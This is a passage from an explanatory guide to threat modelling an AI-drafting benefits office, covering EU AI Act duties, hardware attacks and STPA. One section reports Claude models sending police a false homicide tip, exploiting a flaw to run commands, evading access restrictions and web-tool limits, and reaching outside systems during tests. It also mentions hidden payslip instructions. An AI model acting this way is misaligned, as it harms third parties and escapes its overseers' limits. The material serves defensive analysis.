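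The judges disagreed mainly about motive. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn openly agreed licence terms into grounds for exclusion.

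Like the 1999 definition of a threat, the majority's reading doesn't depend on intent. Under the 1999 definition, a deployer can reasonably list its vendor's usage restrictions as a threat. But the deployer still has to choose a proportionate response, and Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the department had considered.

The exclusion under that law stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

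Whoever wins, a deployer can prepare by working out what would happen without the model. In the invented office, two caseworkers approve 120 drafts in a seven-hour day. If writing a letter from scratch takes 21 minutes, each caseworker can write 20 a day, and the office falls 80 letters behind every day. After two working weeks, 800 households are waiting, and some can't pay their rent. A second model the office has already tested would help, if it came from a different maker and ran on a different cloud. A rule for which claims to decide first would help even without a model.

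### Duties under EU law

Suppose the invented office is in the European Union. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, classes a public authority's use of AI as high-risk if the AI is used to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act makes an exception for systems that do only narrow or preparatory work. The office should still plan for the full high-risk duties, because a model that proposes the decision comes close to the listed use, even though a vendor might argue that drafting is preparatory.

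The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The GDPR already applies, so the office can't postpone its data protection impact assessment.

| Duty | What it involves | Where it overlaps with the threat model |
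|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The system's provider must design it so that people can understand, override and stop it. The office must give the job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. | The questions about operators |
| Other deployer duties | The office must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it and report if it becomes dangerous, keep automatic logs for at least six months, and tell claimants that AI is involved. | The log, the vendor's updates and the flows to the claimant |
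| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Before first use, the office must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, how they could be harmed, who oversees it, and how people can complain. | The purpose, harms and parties |
| Data protection impact assessment | Before high-risk processing of personal data, the office must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and plan how to reduce them. | The diagram and the LINDDUN findings |

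The office can reuse much of its work, because the AI Act lets the rights assessment build on the data protection assessment, and both can draw on the threat model's list of parties. The rights assessment must cover everyone the system is likely to affect, so the office should find the claimant's partner, whom the diagram missed. The data protection assessment also requires the office to ask whether it needs to process the data at all, whereas STRIDE assumes the system will exist. But an office could complete both assessments in general terms and never think of an instruction hidden in a payslip, so it still needs the threat model's element-by-element questions to find threats like that.

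A duty to keep logs can also make a threat worse. Six months of logs help a claimant who appeals, but they also leave more data for an intruder, a court or a new owner to obtain. An analyst using LINDDUN would find a missing log under Non-compliance and an excessive one under Data Disclosure. The office can reduce the conflict by recording the model's version, the time, the figures used and the caseworker who approved the letter, but not the payslip's text.

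Even full compliance would leave some harms in place. If the invented office trained its caseworkers, gave them authority to reject drafts, kept the logs, informed claimants and filed both assessments, it would still send out 2.4 wrong letters a day at the invented error rates. The Act requires the system's design to help people stay aware that they may rely on it too much, but sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. The Act also can't protect claimants from every legal conflict abroad. A US vendor that obeys a court's order to keep prompts may comply with one country's law but cause the office to break its promise to claimants.

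The office can therefore write next to each duty an observation that would show the duty isn't working. For human oversight, this could be caseworkers missing more than a fifth of the errors planted in test drafts. For the duty to inform claimants, it could be tenants learning only at an appeal hearing that a model drafted the refusal.

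## Adding the hardware

The data flow diagram for the invented benefits office now shows the vendor's log, the vendor's subcontractor and the arrival of new model versions, but no machines. A process on this kind of diagram has no location, so the circle for the model looks the same whether the model runs in a locked data centre or on a computer under somebody's desk.

Hardware can connect things that software keeps apart. If two customers' programs use the same memory chip, one may be able to disturb or observe the other. Neither sends the other any data, so the diagram has no arrow between them and nobody asks about the connection. Sensors and ports are also missing from the diagram, because the notation has no symbol for them. TPTM doesn't fill the gap, since its hardware threats mostly concern Bluetooth.

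### A second diagram for the machine

*Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique for manufacturers of connected devices. The analyst diagrams the software as usual, then draws a separate hardware diagram with physical versions of the same shapes. A process becomes a processor, a data store becomes a memory chip, and a trust boundary becomes a circuit board or a casing.

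The technique also adds two new elements. A Physical Link is a part that connects the device to the physical world, such as a microphone, a battery or a motor. An Interface is a connection for communication, such as Wi-Fi, a USB socket or a debugging port. The analyst can connect the two diagrams by noting which chip stores a file or which interface carries a data flow, and then ask the usual STRIDE and LINDDUN questions.

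Without a symbol for hardware, analysts could draw a microphone as a process, a data store or an external entity. Liebl and colleagues suspected that analysts who couldn't decide would leave it out. They tested this with 26 fourth-year students, split into two groups. The students analysed a voice assistant worn on the shoulders, which also monitors health and tries to detect Covid-19 from the sound of a cough. Both groups could draw hardware, but only one had the two new elements.

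| Result | With the new elements | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant attack scenarios per student | 49.9 | 27.3 |
| Relevant scenarios about privacy | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Students who drew the microphone | 93% | 42% |
| Students who drew the battery | 86% | 0% |
| Students who drew the debugging port | 86% | 8% |
| Average working time | 111 minutes | 120 minutes |

The count of relevant scenarios excludes duplicates, implausible attacks and entries that students took straight from the STRIDE or LINDDUN lists. In the group without the new elements, 58% of students omitted the microphone, although the device's main function is listening. The group with the new elements found about 22 scenarios per student through them and 28 through the ordinary elements, so almost all of its advantage came from the new ones.

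However, the new elements came with ready-made stencils, including some labelled microphone, loudspeaker and debugging port, so anyone who scrolled through the list was reminded what to draw. Liebl and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that drawing a part automatically led to more scenarios. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the symbols from that of a good list of parts. This is fairly encouraging for deployers, because a list is easier to adopt than a new notation.

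The paper also contains two reporting errors. It gives the group sizes as 12 with the new elements and 14 without, but the percentages only fit if these are swapped, since 58% is seven students out of 12 and 93% is 13 out of 14. It also calls the privacy result statistically significant in one section and not significant in another. The reported test statistic supports calling it significant. It implies that a randomly chosen student with the new elements would have found more privacy scenarios than a randomly chosen student without them about 96% of the time.

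Finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily make a device safer, and the study didn't compare the students' findings with the device's actual flaws. Liebl also works for the company that makes the modelling software the students used.

Fifteen practitioners from manufacturers and service companies then tried the technique, mostly on their own devices. All of them thought a hardware model was worth making. Fewer, about three quarters of those who answered, saw added value in each of the two new elements, and a few people didn't fully understand the difference between them. One security expert liked the Interface element because "debug interfaces are often overlooked".

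### Drawing the machines behind an AI service

There is no published test of this technique on an AI service, but a deployer can borrow its list of parts. A language model usually runs on accelerators, which are processors built for large numbers of simultaneous calculations. Most are graphics processors, or GPUs. Suppose the invented office also accepts paper documents at a counter and scans them there. Its hardware diagram might include these parts:

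| Part | Element | What the software drawing leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's phone | Physical external entity | Photos of payslips stay on the phone, where anyone who borrows it can find them |
| Counter scanner | Physical Link | The scanner's internal disk keeps copies of documents |
| Caseworker's computer | Physical processor with a USB Interface | Someone could copy draft letters to a memory stick |
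| Accelerator | Physical processor | Other customers' programs may run on it |
| Accelerator's memory | Physical data store | It holds the model, as well as each prompt while the model works on it |
| Data centre | Physical trust boundary | It is in a particular country, and particular people can open the doors |
| Data-centre operator | Physical external entity | Its technicians can touch the machines even if they have no login |

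The scanner would be easy to miss because the software diagram shows documents arriving but not the device they come from. If the office leases the scanner, the leasing company will eventually take it back, along with the payslips stored on its disk.

The analyst can then label each process with the machine that runs it, each store with the disk that holds it, and each flow with the network that carries it. If two parties depend on the same hardware, the analyst asks how one could learn about or affect the other. The vendor's side will have many blanks, even though the office has already split the vendor's box into separate companies. Recent research helps the office decide which blanks to ask the vendor about.

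### What encrypted traffic gives away

Many AI services stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone who can watch the network, such as an internet provider, can still see a pattern in the size and timing of the pieces.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether that pattern reveals a conversation's topic. They asked each of 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone.

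On a scale where 100% means perfect separation, 17 of the 28 models scored above 97%. The paper's text gives 98%, but its detailed results support the lower figure. Amazon's and Google's models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%. McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is less certain because each model was tested on fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, which is too few to measure such a low rate of false alarms. The researchers also advise reading it cautiously.

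McDonald and Bar Or began informing the providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some others had declined to do so or hadn't replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece. On one model that Microsoft hosts, this lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but the researchers think that reduction is probably enough to remove the practical risk from current attacks.

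An analyst could find this threat without drawing any hardware. LINDDUN's Detecting category already covers it, so what the analyst needs is the example.

The threat is small for the invented office. Someone watching its connection to the vendor would see drafts for all claimants on one line, all about housing benefit. The office also has no reason to stream drafts, since nobody reads a letter while the model is writing it. If it asked for each draft in one piece, an observer would see only the total length and the time taken. But if the office later offered claimants a chatbot, a violent partner who controlled the home network might be able to tell that a tenant was asking about moving out.

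### Faults in shared graphics memory

A model consists of billions of numbers, which the accelerator keeps in its memory while the model runs. Memory chips have a weakness called Rowhammer. A program that accesses some rows of memory very rapidly can change the data in neighbouring rows, even if it has no permission to write to them.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They changed only eight bits, the ones and zeros that make up stored data, but changing one bit in the right place lowered the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. They assumed that the attacker and the victim shared a card and that error correction was off. NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn error correction on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

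That advice was sound for only about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, up to 500 times as many as the strongest earlier attack on graphics memory. Error correction can repair one wrong bit in a small block of data, but with so many changes, two or three sometimes fell in the same block. With error correction on, the researchers could crash an A6000 about once an hour and also take control of its host computer.

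They showed this on only one of the four cards, because they had rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn on error correction. A deployer who rents a card may therefore be unable to follow the manufacturer's advice.

NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, owners should combine error correction with controls on which parts of the computer's memory the card can reach, and review who shares their cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that there is no patch and that the researchers think a complete fix needs new hardware. NVIDIA and the researchers found no changed bits on cards with HBM, the kind of memory in many data-centre accelerators. So far, the direct evidence is about workstation cards, though cloud companies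 rent those out too.

STRIDE covers all these effects under tampering, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The software drawing leaves out the attacker, who has to run a program on the same card. An ordinary customer of a hosted model can't do that because the vendor accepts only text. The invented office would be exposed if its vendor rented cards that strangers also use.

The office could catch the worst cases by running the same set of old claims through the model every week, as it already wants to do for new versions. A model that had lost half its accuracy overnight would fail this test whatever the cause, but a smaller change might go unnoticed.

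### Physical attacks that chip makers exclude

Some vendors promise that even their cloud provider cannot read a customer's prompts. They rely on confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory while the program runs. The processor also signs an attestation, a statement of what code it is running, which the customer can check remotely. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, say this replaces a boundary that depends on the cloud provider's policies with one that the chip enforces. All three work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company.

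The chip's boundary holds only if nobody tampers with the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had priced such equipment at around $170,000. With it, they extracted the secret attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false statements about what a machine was running. In one demonstration, the software for using a language model passed NVIDIA's check for confidential computing while running without protection. They also extracted keys from a protected program on AMD's newest server processors.

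Neither chip maker promised a fix. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), which shares the attack's name, says that the company still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the problem by updating existing processors.

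The makers have a reasonable case, because an attacker has to install a device inside the server, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that this is harder in a guarded data centre. Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that physical tampering belongs outside the chip's guarantees, though they note that AMD has added a start-up check against one related attack. They also acknowledge the awkward result that a customer who distrusts the cloud company to run the software has to trust the same company to guard the building.

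This is a problem for customers who chose the technology so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator. It gets worse if they don't know who the operator is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that an attestation certifies what code is running but not where, so an AI provider's customers can't use it to confirm that the machine is in a reputable data centre. The researchers' prototype adds a second signed statement linking the program to a machine belonging to a known cloud company.

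Their solution still depends on that company's honesty. They argue that the company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines. *Attestable Audit* (2026) likewise recommends a neutral host with no incentive to cheat, and suggests cloud companies. The argument is persuasive for the company as a whole, but less so for an individual technician, who could be bribed.

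The W3C guide's warning about scope also applies to chip makers. When Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks, whoever relies on their chips has to deal with those attacks. If the invented office's vendor advertised confidential computing, the office could write in its record of exclusions: "The chip doesn't protect prompts from someone who can open the server. We rely on the data centre's guards, and the contract manager will ask each year who runs the building."

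### When a contract term is enough

Drawing hardware in detail is worthwhile only if the deployer could act on the result. An office that rents a model can't choose the vendor's cards, turn on their error correction or lock the server room. It would have to guess at the details and ask the vendor to make any changes. Drawing the hardware becomes more worthwhile when the deployer controls the machines or makes a promise that depends on them.

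| Situation | What to draw | What to settle by contract |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer sends prompts to a vendor's model | The deployer's own devices, with the vendor's data centre as one box | Who shares the accelerators, how the vendor disguises traffic patterns, where the machines are, and when the vendor must report a hardware incident |
| The deployer rents accelerators and runs its own model | The accelerators, their memory and any other customers on them | Accelerators for the deployer alone, with error correction on |
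| The deployer promises that cloud staff can't read the data | What the chip protects, and everyone who can reach the machine | Who runs the building, and what evidence the deployer will get |
| The deployer owns the machines or puts devices in public places | Every processor, store, sensor and port | Repairs and disposal |

The invented office is in the first situation. It should draw the scanner, the caseworkers' computers and the other department's servers, because it can wipe a disk, block a USB port or ask who has the key to the server room. It should also draw claimants' phones, because although it doesn't control them, it can design the portal to log people out after a few minutes. Contract terms are enough for the vendor's accelerators. If the office later moved the model to its own servers, it would have to draw those too.

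The office can check some of these terms itself. Its engineers can see whether drafts arrive intact, but they can't see who else uses an accelerator or which building it is in. For the terms it can't check, the office could ask for an independent auditor's report and add whatever the report doesn't cover to its record of exclusions.

A contract is a reasonable answer to damage that can be repaired, such as late letters after an accelerator crash, because the vendor can pay compensation. It is a poor answer if the damage would be permanent, as when a violent former partner learns a tenant's new address. To keep that address off the vendor's hardware, the office can leave it out of the prompt and have the letter generator add it from the case file. This adds one arrow to the drawing, from the case file to the letter generator, and three more STRIDE questions. The retrieval service would also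 have to remove the address from any passage it sends to the model, because the tenancy agreement in the document index contains it.

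## Finding failures that no single part causes

Suppose every part of the invented benefits office works as agreed for a month, and nobody attacks the system. The model stays within the vendor's promised limit of 4% wrong drafts. Each caseworker finishes 60 letters a day, as the manager requires, and catches half of the wrong drafts in the seven minutes available for each letter. The manager reads the appeals figures on the day they arrive. The office still sends out 2.4 wrong letters a day, so some tenants can't pay their rent.

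An analyst using STRIDE or LINDDUN looks for something going wrong at an element or a flow, but here each element stays within its limits. The harm comes from the combination of an error rate that the office accepted, a target that leaves little time for checking, and late news of mistakes. The diagram shows none of these, nor the manager, and its arrows represent data rather than commands.

### What students left out

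*Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) found this blind spot in the work of software engineering students at Purdue University. Teams of three or four built an online registry for software packages and analysed its security with STRIDE. The course taught STRIDE alone in autumn 2021 and spring 2023. In autumn 2023 it added a lecture on systems thinking, which means considering how parts affect each other and the whole.

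The researchers picked five teams at random from each term, 15 out of 79, and scored their work from 0 to 3:

| Average score | Autumn 2021 | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2023, with the lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and treating threats with STRIDE | 2.49 | 2.40 | 2.74 |
| Systems thinking overall | 1.65 | 1.45 | 2.55 |
| Relationships between components | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.80 |

The ten teams that had learned only STRIDE used it well, but they wrote little or nothing about threats that arise between components.

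The lecture may not have caused the improvement. The autumn 2023 teams also had new modelling software and a template with a question about a risk that "emerges from the interaction of multiple components". Teams that answered the question would be expected to score higher on relationships. With five teams per term, chance could also explain part of the difference. Deployers could add such a question to a template even more easily than they could add a lecture, but they would still need a way to choose which of the many interactions to examine.

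### Losses, controllers and feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives the analyst a procedure for choosing them. It comes from safety engineering, where people have used it in fields such as aviation and energy. It rests on the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents in complex systems result from inadequate control and can happen without any component breaking.

The analysis has four steps. In the first, the analyst lists losses, which are the outcomes that the people involved want to prevent, and hazards, which are the conditions that can lead to those losses. The invented office can use the four harms it named at the start as its losses. One hazard is that a wrong decision takes effect and nobody corrects it. Another is that a claim is still waiting when the rent falls due.

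The next step is to draw the control structure. A controller is a person, an organisation or a program that can change what something else does, and its commands are control actions. Feedback is the information that comes back to a controller about the results. The invented office has six levels:

| Level | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| City council | Sets the budget; sets the deadline for decisions | A yearly report from the manager |
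| Data protection authority | Orders the office to stop using data | Complaints and breach reports |
| Manager | Sets the daily number of letters; pauses the model | The number of finished letters, every day; appeals figures, after 40 working days |
| Caseworker | Approves, corrects or rejects a draft | The draft, but no news of what happens after the letter leaves |
| Model | Proposes a decision | Nothing about earlier mistakes |
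| Claimant | None | The letter, which may lead to a complaint or an appeal |

The table shows that the manager learns about speed every day but about accuracy only after eight weeks. This is a problem because the manager would naturally prioritise speed.

The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions by considering four ways in which each command could lead to a hazard. Here they are for two of the commands in the invented office:

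| Problem | The caseworker approves a draft | The manager pauses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A correct draft waits while the rent falls due | Errors have risen, but the model keeps drafting |
| Wrongly given | She approves a refusal that mentions a made-up partner | The model was working well, and letters pile up |
| Badly timed | She approves before the tenant's corrected payslip arrives | The pause comes eight weeks after the errors began |
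| Wrong duration | Her approval still counts after the claimant edits the claim | The pause ends before anyone has tested the repaired model |

The office's nine control actions produce 36 questions, fewer than half of the 80 in the first STRIDE analysis. Some versions of STPA divide the problems into more types. One list has nine, including a command sent to the wrong recipient.

In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about and lead to a loss. In one scenario for the invented office, the council shortens the deadline because tenants have complained about delays. The manager raises the daily target from 60 letters to 70, which leaves caseworkers six minutes for each, so they catch fewer errors. The manager sees only that output has risen. Everyone has responded sensibly to the information they had.

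Even without the higher target, the office sends 2.4 × 40 = 96 wrong letters before the first appeals figures can show a problem. A tenant may phone the next day, but a single call looks like an isolated mistake. The figures will also understate the problem. If one in ten recipients appeals, 96 wrong letters lead to about ten appeals, and people who received too much money have no reason to appeal.

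### Two safety requirements

The analyst can turn these findings into safety requirements, which are rules that would prevent an unsafe control action or remove one of its causes. In the invented office, the manager fails to pause the model in time because accurate feedback comes too late. So the first requirement is that someone who didn't approve the letters re-checks 20 of them at random every day and reports the results to the manager each week.

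Normally, 2% of letters are wrong, so a weekly sample of 100 contains two on average. Finding one or two therefore doesn't suggest that anything has changed. Six or more would turn up by chance less than once a year. If a new version of the model raised the share of wrong letters to 8%, a reviewer who recognised every wrong letter would have an 82% chance of finding at least six in the first full week. By then 48 wrong letters would have gone out, compared with 384 if the manager waited for the appeals figures.

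The second requirement follows from that threshold. If at least six of the 100 letters are wrong, the manager must pause the model the same day, without asking the council.

Both requirements have drawbacks that the analyst has to trace through the control structure. Re-checking 20 letters at seven minutes each takes a third of a working day. The office needs a third person to do it, because the two caseworkers would otherwise have less time for their own drafts.

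A full pause would put the office 80 letters behind every day, so the manager might pause the model only for refusals. The caseworkers would then write 30 refusals a day themselves, at 21 minutes each. That would take 630 of their 840 minutes and leave just over two minutes for each of the other 90 drafts. If they caught only a quarter of the errors in that time, the office would send 90 × 0.04 × 0.75 = 2.7 wrong letters a day at the normal 4% error rate. That is more than the 2.4 it started with, even without counting mistakes in the refusals. The pause works only with extra staff or a longer deadline, which only the council can grant in the invented office.

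### Mapping a Dutch welfare tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) applies STPA to a real system much like the invented one. An unnamed Dutch city publishes a register of the algorithms it uses, which listed 18 at the time. One of them, Avola, applies the written rules on welfare benefits and recommends a decision to a caseworker. As in the invented system, the caseworker has to catch its mistakes, although Avola isn't a language model.

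Eight people took part in the study: four city employees, two employees of municipal ombudsmen (officials who mediate between citizens and the city) and two people from civil society groups. Six joined three-hour mapping workshops. Each received a large printed map of Avola and the bodies around it, based mainly on the register, and added whatever was missing. The researchers merged the six maps into one and carried out the rest of the STPA themselves.

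The participants' additions reflected their jobs. City staff added the politicians who commission both Avola and the register. People from the civil society groups added ways to complain, including the data protection authority and the civil courts, and asked whether the city's impact assessments still applied to the version in use. The ombudsmen's staff added the least. One of them said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

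The analysis identified three losses: wrongful denial of benefits, a decline in the tool's performance, and citizens' inability to contest a decision. In one scenario, the tool, Avola, makes a wrong recommendation because a citizen's data are out of date, and the caseworker approves it because the tool supposedly just implements the law. The citizen complains, but the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody examines complaints together, the developers never learn of a pattern or correct the tool.

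The city's own rights assessment makes this scenario more plausible. Its answer to a question about error measures describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city was therefore in the same position as the invented office's manager, except that it had no figures to wait for.

These failures are possible, not observed, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. No caseworkers, benefit claimants or developers took part. It is also unclear how much the workshops contributed, because the finding about errors came from an internal document the city shared rather than from anyone's map. De Troya and colleagues say the scenarios would not have been evident from the register alone. That is believable, but the register's entry on the impact assessments recorded little more than that the city had done them.

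### A false tip and slow feedback

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". When the model came to a police page with a form, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

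The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

There was no outside attacker. The model's fabrication was a fault, so this isn't a pure case of sound parts combining badly. But the fault could reach the police only because the test ran on live websites and the instructions left a gap. In STPA terms, submitting the form was a control action that shouldn't have been taken, and stopping the test was one that nobody took in time. A STRIDE analysis of the police website would probably have included false tips, since anyone can fill in the form. To find the same threat, an analyst at Anthropic would first have had to include arrows from the test to other people's websites in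 the system diagram.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar incidents, some of them on US government websites. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around the restriction instead of stopping.

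False information about the situation had contributed to more serious incidents earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. An analyst who checked each company's work separately could easily have missed the open connection, because each company might reasonably have assumed that the other had closed it.

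One of the four incidents happened in January. The transcripts had existed all along, but Anthropic found the incident only in August or later, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some of the tests with internet access. Records provide feedback only when they reach someone who can act on them. In the drawing of the invented office, the log still has an arrow going in but none coming out, so no one is shown receiving its records.

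By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". An STPA analyst might well have recommended this step, because it limits what the model can do until feedback is good enough to control it.

### STPA and STRIDE on the same ship

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) compares the three methods on a model of a computer-controlled ship. STPA-Sec is a variant of STPA that includes attacks among the causes of unsafe control actions. CORAS is another risk assessment method.

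Sahay and colleagues used STPA-Sec to find 17 unsafe control actions for a single command, the one that starts the pump for the ballast tanks. These tanks hold water to keep the ship balanced. In one case, the engine controller receives wrong figures from the bridge and starts the pump as instructed, and the water reaches a level that could damage or sink the ship. They consider finding such failures a main advantage of the method, because each component works properly and the weakness lies in how the components interact.

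An analyst could find part of this threat with STRIDE by asking whether someone could tamper with the figures on their way from the bridge. STRIDE has no question about a genuine command that runs the pump for too long. It covers attacks on what passes between two components, especially in the per-interaction version, but not a correct message that has a harmful effect. This helps to explain why Joshi and colleagues write that STRIDE doesn't account for interactions, while Sahay and colleagues chose it partly because it does.

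The figure of 17 doesn't measure how much better STPA-Sec is. Some of the entries describe causes, such as a congested communication channel, which the method leaves to a later step, so another analyst might combine several entries. Sahay and colleagues recommend using the methods together, with STRIDE's threats as input to make STPA-Sec more structured.

### When to run STPA

STPA takes a lot of work. De Troya and colleagues considered it too complex to ask their participants to complete, so the workshops covered only the map. One pump command alone has seventeen entries, so the analysis of a whole ship would probably be very long. The invented office keeps its list to 36 questions by including only commands that relate to its four harms, and it would write scenarios only for the worst answers.

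The results also depend on who draws the control structure. In the Dutch study, city staff saw a hierarchy of politicians, while civil society groups saw ways to complain. An office that drew its structure alone might leave out the tribunal, as the table of six levels did, even though the appeals figures depend on it. Asking a tenants' adviser and a caseworker to correct the structure would be a simple precaution.

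A more basic difficulty is that STPA does not prompt analysts to consider attackers. An analyst at the invented office would find that a caseworker might approve a wrong draft, and would ask why the draft could be wrong, but nothing in the four steps would suggest white text in a payslip as a cause. STPA-Sec allows for such causes, but the analyst still needs a source of them. STPA also has no equivalent of LINDDUN's questions about linking or identifying people, so an analyst could miss a vendor building profiles of tenants while every command in the office was safe.

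STPA is therefore worth running alongside STRIDE and LINDDUN when a decision passes through several levels, when harm takes weeks to show, or when the model can act without approval. A change in the daily target or the model's version is a good reason to repeat it. An office that uses a model only to search its own manuals probably needs only the one extra question from the Purdue template.

The analyst can also pass results between the methods. The hidden instruction, which the STRIDE analysis covers, becomes one more cause of a wrong approval in the STPA scenarios. In the other direction, the weekly re-check adds a reviewer to the invented office's diagram, along with an arrow from the case file. These two elements raise five more STRIDE questions and nine more LINDDUN questions. One is whether a caseworker could find out in advance which letters the reviewer will see, and then check only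 those carefully.

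## Ranking threats, assigning them and judging completeness

The invented benefits office now has several lists of threats, from STRIDE, LINDDUN, STPA and the extra questions about people, outside bodies and hardware. The lists overlap. For example, the hidden instruction in a payslip is both a STRIDE finding and a cause of wrong approvals in the STPA scenarios. The office needs a single list before it can decide what to fix first.

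### Merging the lists

A workable rule is to merge two entries if the same thing goes wrong in the same place and the same fix would deal with both. The analyst made two entries for the neighbour's rent appearing in a claimant's letter, one under STRIDE's information disclosure and one under LINDDUN's extension as a leak from the system to a user. They are the same threat because in both cases the retrieval service fetches the wrong passage.

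The hidden instruction and the made-up partner should stay separate threats, although both can lead to a wrong letter. Having the document reader extract only text that a person could see on the page would stop the hidden instruction, but it wouldn't stop the model from inventing a partner whom no document mentions.

Microsoft's documentation for STRIDE also allows "reduction", which means analysing similar elements as one. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), all the student teams did this. Once they had recorded eavesdropping as a threat to one data flow, they didn't repeat it for the others. This saves a lot of work, but it is safe only when the flows connect the same parties. In the invented office, the flows to the claimant and to the vendor may use the same encryption, but only the vendor can store what it receives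 in a log for its engineers.

### Why scores fail for rare and legal threats

STRIDE and LINDDUN sort threats by type, which is a poor guide to their importance. Information disclosure could mean that a stranger learns a tenant's rent, or that a violent man learns where his former wife now lives. How likely and harmful each threat is depends on the deployment, which was unknown when the tables were written.

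STRIDE once had a companion scheme called DREAD, in which analysts rated damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Beyer notes that it fell out of favour because the ratings were subjective. LINDDUN has a step for setting priorities (Wuyts, 2015, *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures*), but analysts have to choose their own scale.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to assess each threat for impact and likelihood. Many teams score both from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. This is reasonable when the office can count how often something happens, as it can with wrong drafts. Scoring also makes people explain their priorities, which helps when a list has hundreds of entries.

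Multiplying likelihood by severity works badly for rare threats. A portal that loads slowly every morning might get 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity. A violent former partner who finds a tenant's new address might get 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity. Both score 5, although the first is a nuisance and the second could lead to a death.

Legal threats are harder still, because the office has almost nothing to base a likelihood on. Suppose its vendor has gone ten years without a court order to keep deleted prompts. Even if the chance of an order were 26% a year, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of ten years without one. The office could therefore justify a likelihood of either 1 or 4. With a severity of 4, the threat would score either 4, near the bottom of the list, or 16, near the top.

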